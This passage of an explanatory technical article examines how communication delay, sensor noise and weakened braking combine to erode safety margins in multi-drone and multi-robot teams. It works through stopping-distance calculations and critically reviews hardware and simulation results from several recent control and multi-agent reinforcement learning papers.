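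Protection against delay can amplify noise. Suppose a drone receives a neighbour's positions 0.1 s late and estimates its current position by extrapolating from the last two, which are 0.03 s apart. If the error in each received position has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error from noise in the extrapolated position has a standard deviation of about 5.5 cm. Using more readings reduces this error, but the predictor then reacts later when the neighbour turns or brakes.

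Neither averaging nor extrapolation helps a drone with weak brakes, because its data may be perfect and the error appears only when it brakes hard. Training with noise can still help indirectly if the policy learns to keep more distance, which is useful whatever the cause of the error.

### The two drones with all three errors

In the head-on example, two drones fly at 1 m/s each and must start braking when the gap between them is 0.80 m under ideal conditions. Data that are 0.1 s old raise this gap to 1.02 m, measurement errors raise it to 0.90 m, and a loss of 0.5 m/s² of braking raises it to 0.97 m. Adding the three separate increases to 0.80 m gives 1.29 m, which isn't enough when all three imperfections occur together.

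The neighbour's measured speed is 1 m/s, but its true speed may have been 1.1 m/s. It may then have accelerated at 2.5 m/s² for 0.1 s, because a disturbance that weakens its brakes by 0.5 m/s² can also push it forward. Since the measurement, it has travelled up to

1.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2.5 × 0.1² = 0.1225 m

and may have reached a speed of

1.1 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 1.35 m/s.

With only 1.5 m/s² of braking, it needs

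1.35² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.6075 m

to stop. The other drone, which knows its own speed, needs 1² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.333 m. The possible position error of 0.05 m and the required separation of 0.3 m add another 0.35 m. The drone must therefore start braking when the measured gap is

0.1225 + 0.6075 + 0.333 + 0.35 = 1.41 m.

This is 12 cm more than the sum of the separate increases, and 11 of those 12 cm come from the neighbour's stopping distance. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the extra speed from noise adds more distance when delay has already raised the speed. Weaker brakes then lengthen the whole distance by a third.

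The table shows how far apart the drones stop in the worst case if the designer has allowed for only some of the errors:

| Designer allowed for | Braking starts at | Noise only | Weak brakes only | Delay only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 0.13 m | 0.08 m | Collision |
| Noise | 0.90 m | 0.30 m | 0.24 m | 0.18 m | Collision |
| Weak brakes | 0.97 m | 0.36 m | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | Collision |
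| Delay | 1.02 m | 0.42 m | 0.35 m | 0.30 m | Collision |
| Sum of separate increases | 1.29 m | 0.69 m | 0.62 m | 0.57 m | 0.18 m |
| All three together | 1.41 m | 0.81 m | 0.75 m | 0.69 m | 0.30 m |

A margin designed for communication delay also protects against measurement noise and dynamics disturbances, as long as only one of the three occurs at a time. But no margin designed for a single imperfection prevents a collision when all three occur together. An engineer who tests them one at a time could therefore approve a team of agents that collide in the field.

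Simple addition works better for robots that set their velocity directly, because they have no braking distance to multiply the errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BIG-CBF*, use this approach for a wheeled robot among obstacles. Their safety margin is

relative speed × delay + β × position uncertainty + execution error + movement between control steps

where the position uncertainty is a standard deviation and β is a constant. In their simulations, the delay was 0.1 s, β was 2 and the allowance for movement between steps was 2.5 cm. They also required a basic clearance of 10 cm. At a relative speed of 0.8 m/s, and with an assumed position uncertainty of 5 cm, these add up to about 30 cm, not counting execution error.

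### What larger margins cost

With a 30 cm margin on each side, the robot needs an opening about 60 cm wider than itself. Slowing to 0.2 m/s reduces the margin by only 6 cm per side, so the robot may have no route through a narrow building.

Caution also lengthens journeys. Li, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a planner that chooses between six manoeuvres, such as passing on the left or waiting. One version used the same uncertainty estimates as the safety filter, and the other used a fixed margin of 30 cm. On a real robot, the filter intervened in 27% of control steps with the shared estimates, compared with 39% with the fixed margin. But the average journey took 13.2 s instead of 11.8 s, partly because the robot chose to wait more often.

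A robot can also get stuck without breaking any safety rule. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a barrier filter removes the forward motion but doesn't steer the robot left or right. In 450 simulated runs with the filter alone, the robot never collided, but it reached its goal in only 69%. It never reached its goal in a scene with several stationary obstacles. With the planner that used the shared estimates, it reached its goal in 99.8% of all runs, again without a collision. All the methods used the same filter with the same margins, so these results don't show how many failures were due to the size of the margins. In a team, the problem can be worse because two cautious robots may each wait for the other to move.

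If a margin is too large, the filter may find no permitted action. A drone between two others that are 2 m apart can keep 0.9 m away from both, but not 1.1 m. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested one of the other planners on the real robot, the filter found no solution in 1.4% of control steps, or three to four times in an average run. For such cases, the designer must decide which rule the robot may break, or give it an emergency manoeuvre.

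The right amount of protection depends on how large the errors actually are. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) reports that, in a simulated control problem, the most robust policies performed worse than less robust ones when nothing disturbed the agents, but their performance declined much less as disturbances grew.

A margin can also reduce the need for messages. In *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025), two simulated vehicles had to be within a certain distance of each other at set times despite measurement noise. The more powerful vehicle deliberately stayed closer than required, which left room for the other's disturbances, and it needed only one message.

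### Worst-case or probabilistic margins?

The 1.41 m in the example protects the drones even if every error reaches its limit at the same moment. If each error comes close to its limit in 5% of encounters, and the errors are independent, all three do so in only one encounter out of 8,000, but the drones would keep the full distance in every encounter. A probabilistic margin reduces this distance by accepting a small risk.

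For a rough estimate, suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the limits in the example are two standard deviations from the mean. One part of the delay error isn't random: a neighbour at constant speed always covers 10 cm in 0.1 s. The designer has to add this part in full. The random parts mostly don't peak together, so their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

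| Accepted risk per encounter | Gap at which braking must start |
|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.13 m |
| 0.1% | 1.25 m |
| 0.002% | 1.37 m |
| Worst case within the limits | 1.41 m |

This estimate ignores how the errors multiply one another, so the true gaps are somewhat larger. Even so, the probabilistic margin saves 28 cm at a risk of 2.3% but only 4 cm at 0.002%. The earlier ten-drone example needed about that lower risk per pair to keep the team risk at 0.1%. The probabilistic margin therefore saves the most distance where a higher risk is acceptable because a violation does little harm, such as when a drone briefly enters another's safety margin without touching it.

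The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. Gusty wind can simultaneously weaken braking, shake the sensors and make neighbours accelerate unexpectedly. If the three errors always rise together, they all reach their limits in 2.3% of encounters, and keeping the risk at that level requires the full 1.41 m margin instead of 1.13 m. A worst-case margin does not depend on how the errors are related, which is the main argument for using it when a collision could injure someone.

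However, a worst-case guarantee holds only if errors stay within the limits it assumes. *Communication-aware Synthesis of Safe Controllers for Discrete-Time Linear Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for errors that come from the agents' own estimates. Each agent estimates the states of agents it can't observe directly. The method, which works for linear models, calculates how far errors in these estimates can push the team off course, then designs the estimators, controllers and safe set together. Radio delays and gusts often have no firm upper limit, which favours a probabilistic margin.

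The margin in *BIG-CBF* combines the two approaches, using a bound for execution error and a multiple, β, of the standard deviation for obstacle positions. Li, Wang and colleagues state that its protection depends on the total covering the actual error. They set β to 1 on the real robot, and a normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation towards the obstacle 16% of the time. The robot still touched nothing in its 15 runs with the shared estimates, perhaps because the other terms left enough room.

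## What have tests on real robots and vehicles shown?

A hardware test shows whether a policy copes with the combination of delays, sensor errors and disturbances present during the test. It shows how much delay or noise the policy tolerates only if the researchers measure or deliberately vary them. Def-MARL and GCBF+, whose proofs assume perfect conditions, have both controlled real drones in flight without a collision, but neither set of tests varied the delay or noise.

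### Def-MARL in a narrow corridor

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on small Crazyflie quadrotors. In the CORRIDOR task, three drones had to fly through a narrow gap and cover three goals. A run succeeded if the drones covered every goal and all stayed safe throughout.

The researchers compared Def-MARL with two forms of model predictive control. In the centralised form, one computer planned for all three drones. In the decentralised form, each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity.

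| Method | Goals assigned in advance? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 16 of 16 |
| Centralised predictive control | No | 0 of 16 |
| Centralised predictive control | Yes | 14 of 16 |
| Decentralised predictive control | Yes | 10 of 16 |

The centralised method failed because drones didn't reach the goals, not because they were unsafe. Without assigned goals, only the drone closest to the goals tried to reach them, and the others stayed on the far side of the corridor. Even with assigned goals, a drone sometimes got stuck there. Def-MARL's drones had learned to cross one by one. Two failures in 16 are too few to show that Def-MARL is better than the centralised method with assigned goals. If the two methods were equally good, both failures would still fall on the centralised side by chance about one time in four.

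The decentralised method had safety violations because the drones didn't always move as their neighbours predicted. In each violation, one drone entered another's safety margin, but the drones never touched.

Zhang and colleagues also sent seven drones, all they had, through the same corridor, which made it much more crowded. Def-MARL succeeded in all nine runs.

In a second task, INSPECT, two drones had to keep a third in view while it flew a figure of eight around obstacles. They also had to stay out of a zone around it. Each method again had 16 runs:

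| Method | Runs without a violation | Average time steps with the target out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 | 85.5 |
| Centralised predictive control | 16 | 206 |
| Decentralised predictive control | 7 | 251 |

With Def-MARL, the drones waited on opposite sides of the obstacles and took turns watching the target. The centralised method was just as safe but moved only the nearer drone.

These perfect scores don't show that Def-MARL is safer on hardware than in simulation, where 97.9% of agents stayed safe in CORRIDOR. With three agents per run, that means a violation in roughly 2% to 6% of runs, depending on how many agents each violation involves. At those rates, the chance of seeing no violations in 16 runs is between 35% and 70%.

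### GCBF+ among obstacles

Zhang and colleagues flew GCBF+ on the same type of drone. In the main test, six drones started on a circle and each swapped places with the one opposite, so their paths all crossed near the middle. They did this 32 times without a collision. The researchers also recorded how close the drones came to one another in each trial. Unlike a collision count, this shows whether the drones avoided each other easily or only just.

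Three other tests were harder but shorter:

- With large stationary obstacles in the way, six drones swapped places successfully in all eight trials. Crazyflies carry no laser scanner, so the computer calculated what a scanner would have measured from each drone's estimated position.
- A person carried another drone around on a tripod as a moving obstacle. It was as large as the other drones and moved at up to their top speed, and they had no advance knowledge of its path. They kept a safe distance in the flight shown.
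- Four drones took off from small ground robots driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot diagonally opposite.

The moving obstacle is the most interesting of these for safety, because the GCBF+ theorem assumes that every agent follows the trained policy, which the obstacle does not. One successful flight doesn't show how often the drones would avoid such an obstacle.

### Which errors did the drones face?

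In both studies, a single laptop calculated the commands for every drone 50 times per second. The drones' positions came from Lighthouse, an indoor positioning system with four base stations around the flight area. For Def-MARL, the laptop imitated distributed control by giving each drone's policy only the information that drone would have had locally.

The drones didn't send each other messages, so none could arrive late or get lost. The radio link between the drones and the laptop must have caused some delay, but neither study reports how much. Because the laptop kept one record of where every drone was, two drones couldn't act on conflicting data about each other, which is one of the main dangers of communication delay. In the flight tests of Robust MADER, by contrast, drones sent each other messages, and the researchers measured how long the messages were delayed.

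Measurement noise was also present, since no positioning system is exact. Lighthouse covers a small space from all four corners, so it probably measures position much more accurately than satellite navigation outdoors or a camera on a moving drone. Neither study reports the size of the position errors or adds artificial noise to the measurements.

The tests are most informative about dynamics disturbances. GCBF+ was trained on a double integrator, a model in which a drone reaches any commanded acceleration instantly. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The laptop therefore used the simple model to calculate where the drone should be and how fast it should be flying 50 ms later, and sent the result as a target. A conventional onboard controller then steered towards the target and corrected deviations. The successful flights show that this combination can make up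 for a simplified model, at least in still air, but they don't show how the learned policy would perform without the onboard controller.

Engineers could test delay with the same equipment. The laptop already controls what each policy receives, so it could delay the neighbours' states by five control steps (0.1 s) and then by ten. The minimum distances at each setting would show how much the delay had reduced the safety margin.

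### What do 16 successful runs prove?

If a policy fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy that fails in 17% of runs, or about one in six, would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 16 runs of Def-MARL's CORRIDOR test. The 16 successes therefore rule out failure rates above 17% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

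| Test | Successful runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL, CORRIDOR, three drones | 16 of 16 | 17% |
| Def-MARL, CORRIDOR, seven drones | 9 of 9 | 28% |
| GCBF+, swapping places | 32 of 32 | 9% |
| GCBF+, stationary obstacles | 8 of 8 | 31% |

The true failure rates may be far lower. To show that they are, the researchers would need many more runs, all without a failure:

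| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, the number of runs required is about three divided by the rate. If one run fails, the number required for a 1% rate rises from 299 to 473.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of less than one collision per 1,000 hours, a team has to operate the system for about 3,000 hours without a collision. That would take 360,000 runs of half a minute, a typical length in a laboratory. Direct testing is hardly practical for rates this low, so engineers also need simulations or proofs.

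Testing whether delay makes a policy less safe also takes many runs. Suppose the failure rate is 1% with fresh data and 5% with data 0.1 s old. An engineer needs nearly 300 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Comparing minimum distances can reveal the effect with far fewer runs, because every run provides a measurement, even when there is no failure.

These calculations count independent runs rather than robots. Koirala and Campbell simulated four communicating robots in 50 runs per setting and pooled the results as 200 agent trials. But when two robots collide, both fail, so these 200 results contain less information than 200 separate runs would.

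The rates also apply only to conditions like those in the test. Thousands of flights in a calm hall would provide little evidence about flights in wind.

### Model cars that exchange messages

A test with model cars is more relevant to delayed communication. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025, revised 2026), Smith, Ahmad and colleagues tested their method, RSR-RSMARL, on one-tenth-scale cars. Each car carried its own computer and sent data to the others by Wi-Fi.

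The policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, braking or keeping the current speed, and a conventional controller turns it into steering and motor commands. The method protects against errors in three ways.

During training, the CARLA simulator creates delay by storing past states and giving the agents those instead of current ones. In some versions the delay is fixed at one, two or five time steps, and in another it varies randomly from zero to five.

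It also trains a second value network to estimate how badly an action could turn out if the observations are wrong. The policy then learns to avoid actions whose worst case is very bad.

Finally, a safety filter checks each manoeuvre with the barrier function

h = gap to the vehicle ahead − c·v − Δ

where v is the car's own speed, and c and Δ are constants that set the margin. If no manoeuvre passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

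#### Results in simulation

Smith and colleagues tested each version in 50 simulated episodes. They describe the results as averages, but the collision figures are more plausible as totals. With a fixed delay of two steps, these were:

| Version | Delay in training? | Safety filter? | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Domain randomisation | No, noise instead | Apparently not | 10 |
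| Safe-RMM | No | Yes | 15 |
| RSR-RSMARL without the filter | Yes | No | 42 |
| The same without worst-case learning | Yes | No | 45 |

The filter made the largest difference. Removing it raised collisions from 2 to 42, while Safe-RMM, which has a filter but was trained without delay, had 15. Worst-case learning had little effect on its own, since 42 and 45 collisions are too close to tell apart. No test removed only worst-case learning and kept the filter, so the contribution of worst-case learning to the full method is unknown.

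Smith and colleagues conclude that training with noise doesn't address delay. They compared RSR-RSMARL with a policy trained by domain randomisation, which varies the simulation at random so that the real world resembles one more variation. Here, only the noise in the observations varied. The resulting policy had five times as many collisions as RSR-RSMARL, but it apparently had no safety filter, which could explain the whole difference. A fair test would give both policies the same filter, or give neither one. The delay-aware policy that also lacked a filter had 42 collisions, compared with 10 for the policy trained with noise.

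Domain randomisation can also include delay, as in the version of RSR-RSMARL that trained with random delays of zero to five steps. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) applies the idea to a whole network, using a simple simulation as a rough stand-in for real networks. Which errors an engineer should randomise therefore depends on which errors the robots will meet.

#### Did longer delays cause more collisions?

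In this simulation, they didn't:

| Delay in training and testing | Collisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 120 |
| Two steps | 2 | 125 |
| Five steps | 1 | 162 |
| Random, zero to five steps | 0 | 140 |

The collision counts are too small to show a trend. If the two-step and random-delay versions were equally safe, both collisions would occur in the two-step version by chance about one time in four. With a simpler low-level controller, the result was again two collisions against none. Together, these results suggest that random delays in training may help, but they are not conclusive.

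The average reward was highest with the longest delay, probably because training runs differ by chance, by as much as 40 points. A longer delay can't raise the best achievable reward, because a car with data one step old could store them and use them four steps later. Chance could also explain some of the differences in collisions between methods, but probably not a gap as large as 2 against 42.

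Each fixed-delay policy also seems to have been tested at the delay it was trained on, so the table doesn't show how a policy performs when the delay is longer than that, which is the more dangerous case in practice.

#### Results on the model cars

The cars drove on a three-lane miniature highway and on a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. On the highway, they had these collisions:

| Version | No obstacle | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
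|---|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL, fixed or random delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSR-RSMARL without messages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| RSR-RSMARL without the filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Among cars with the same low-level controller, the delay-aware versions with a filter were also the fastest. For example, with two obstacles and the more advanced controller, they took 34.5 to 35.2 s on the highway, compared with 36.1 s for Safe-RMM.

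Smith and colleagues don't state how many runs these figures represent, so nobody can convert them into failure rates. If there was one run per setting, each delay-aware version completed six runs without a collision, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. The oval and the highway have the same collision counts for every version and number of obstacles. Independent random events would hardly ever match this exactly, so the oval results add little evidence.

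The results match the simulation in that the filter helps and the full method does best. The cars without messages also did worse than those with them, although two collisions are weak evidence. The filter's intervention rate is a better indication of the value of messages. In dense traffic, the filter corrected 18.7% of actions without messages and 11.4% with them.

#### How old were the messages?

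Smith and colleagues measured a latency of 10 to 20 ms, at most a fifth of the 100 ms between the policy's actions. A delay this short would hardly have tested the delay-aware training by itself.

But the cars sent messages only five times per second, so data that were 10 to 20 ms old on arrival could be up to 220 ms old just before the next message. The average age was about 115 ms. At the simulation's target speed of 1 m/s, a car travels 22 cm in 220 ms. The cars therefore had to cope with data up to about two policy steps old, almost entirely because of the wait between messages.

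According to Smith and colleagues, real vehicle networks have latencies of 50 to 200 ms. At five messages per second, the data could be up to 400 ms old. If the simulator's time steps are 100 ms long, that age is within the range of random delays used in training. One lost message would raise it to 600 ms, which is outside the range.

#### Does the filter guarantee safety?

Smith and colleagues write that the filter guarantees safety for each car. With old data, this is true only if the margin Δ covers the largest error that the old data can cause. In the published training algorithm, the filter evaluates the barrier function at a delayed state, which includes the car's own position. If the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 1 m/s and this state is 0.2 s old, Δ must include an extra 20 cm for this error alone.

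Each model car's own sensors give it fresher data about itself, and the main risk comes from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle was driving at 1 m/s when it sent its last message and then braked at 2 m/s², its speed after 0.2 s is 0.6 m/s. A filter that relies on the message would underestimate how fast the gap is shrinking by 0.4 m/s.

Smith and colleagues widen the filter's margins to allow for uncertainty but don't derive the extra distance from a limit on delay, noise or braking. Without such a limit, the barrier condition guarantees safety only for the ideal model. The simulation results are consistent with this, as cars with the filter still had two collisions at a delay of two steps and one at a delay of five. Other vehicles in the simulation may have caused some of these collisions, but a guarantee against collisions would have to cover that case or explicitly exclude it.

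### Choosing a speed to match the delay

The designers of a pair of four-legged robots did calculate a margin from a measured delay. In *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), two robots that are physically joined send maps of the ground around them to a central computer, which guides both. The transmission takes 25 ms on average, and the policy's update rate of 20 Hz adds another 50 ms. The designers assumed a total delay of 100 ms and a safety distance of 10 cm to the nearest obstacle. They therefore limited each robot's speed to

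0.10 m / 0.10 s = 1 m/s.

At the speed limit, a robot moves no further than its safety distance before it can react to new data. With a delay of 200 ms, the limit would be 0.5 m/s.

The safety distance is still not a worst-case guarantee, because 100 ms is an average. Whenever a map takes longer than that, a robot at full speed can travel the whole safety distance before it reacts. The formula also does not include braking distance. A robot that slows down at 2 m/s² needs another 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, two and a half times the safety distance.

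Low speed may also explain why some policies tolerate infrequent messages. *LEARN* (2025) describes a learned policy for very small quadrotors. In more than 50 trials, apparently simulated, the drones exchanged their states less often than usual but still succeeded in over 95% of cases when flying straight and over 85% when swapping places. Reported collision rates for straight flight were below 4%, which may be acceptable for toys weighing a few grams but not for delivery drones. The researchers attribute the success rates partly to an average speed below 1 m/s, and warn that a sudden change of velocity, for example after hitting an obstacle, could sharply raise the risk of a collision.

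Tests with larger teams have relied on simulation. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* simulates teams of up to 100 robots and measures both collisions and how often a safety layer changes a robot's command. But the robots also lose messages during training, so the experiment tests how well they handle a loss rate they have trained for. A warehouse operator would also need to know how they perform when the network is worse than it was in training.
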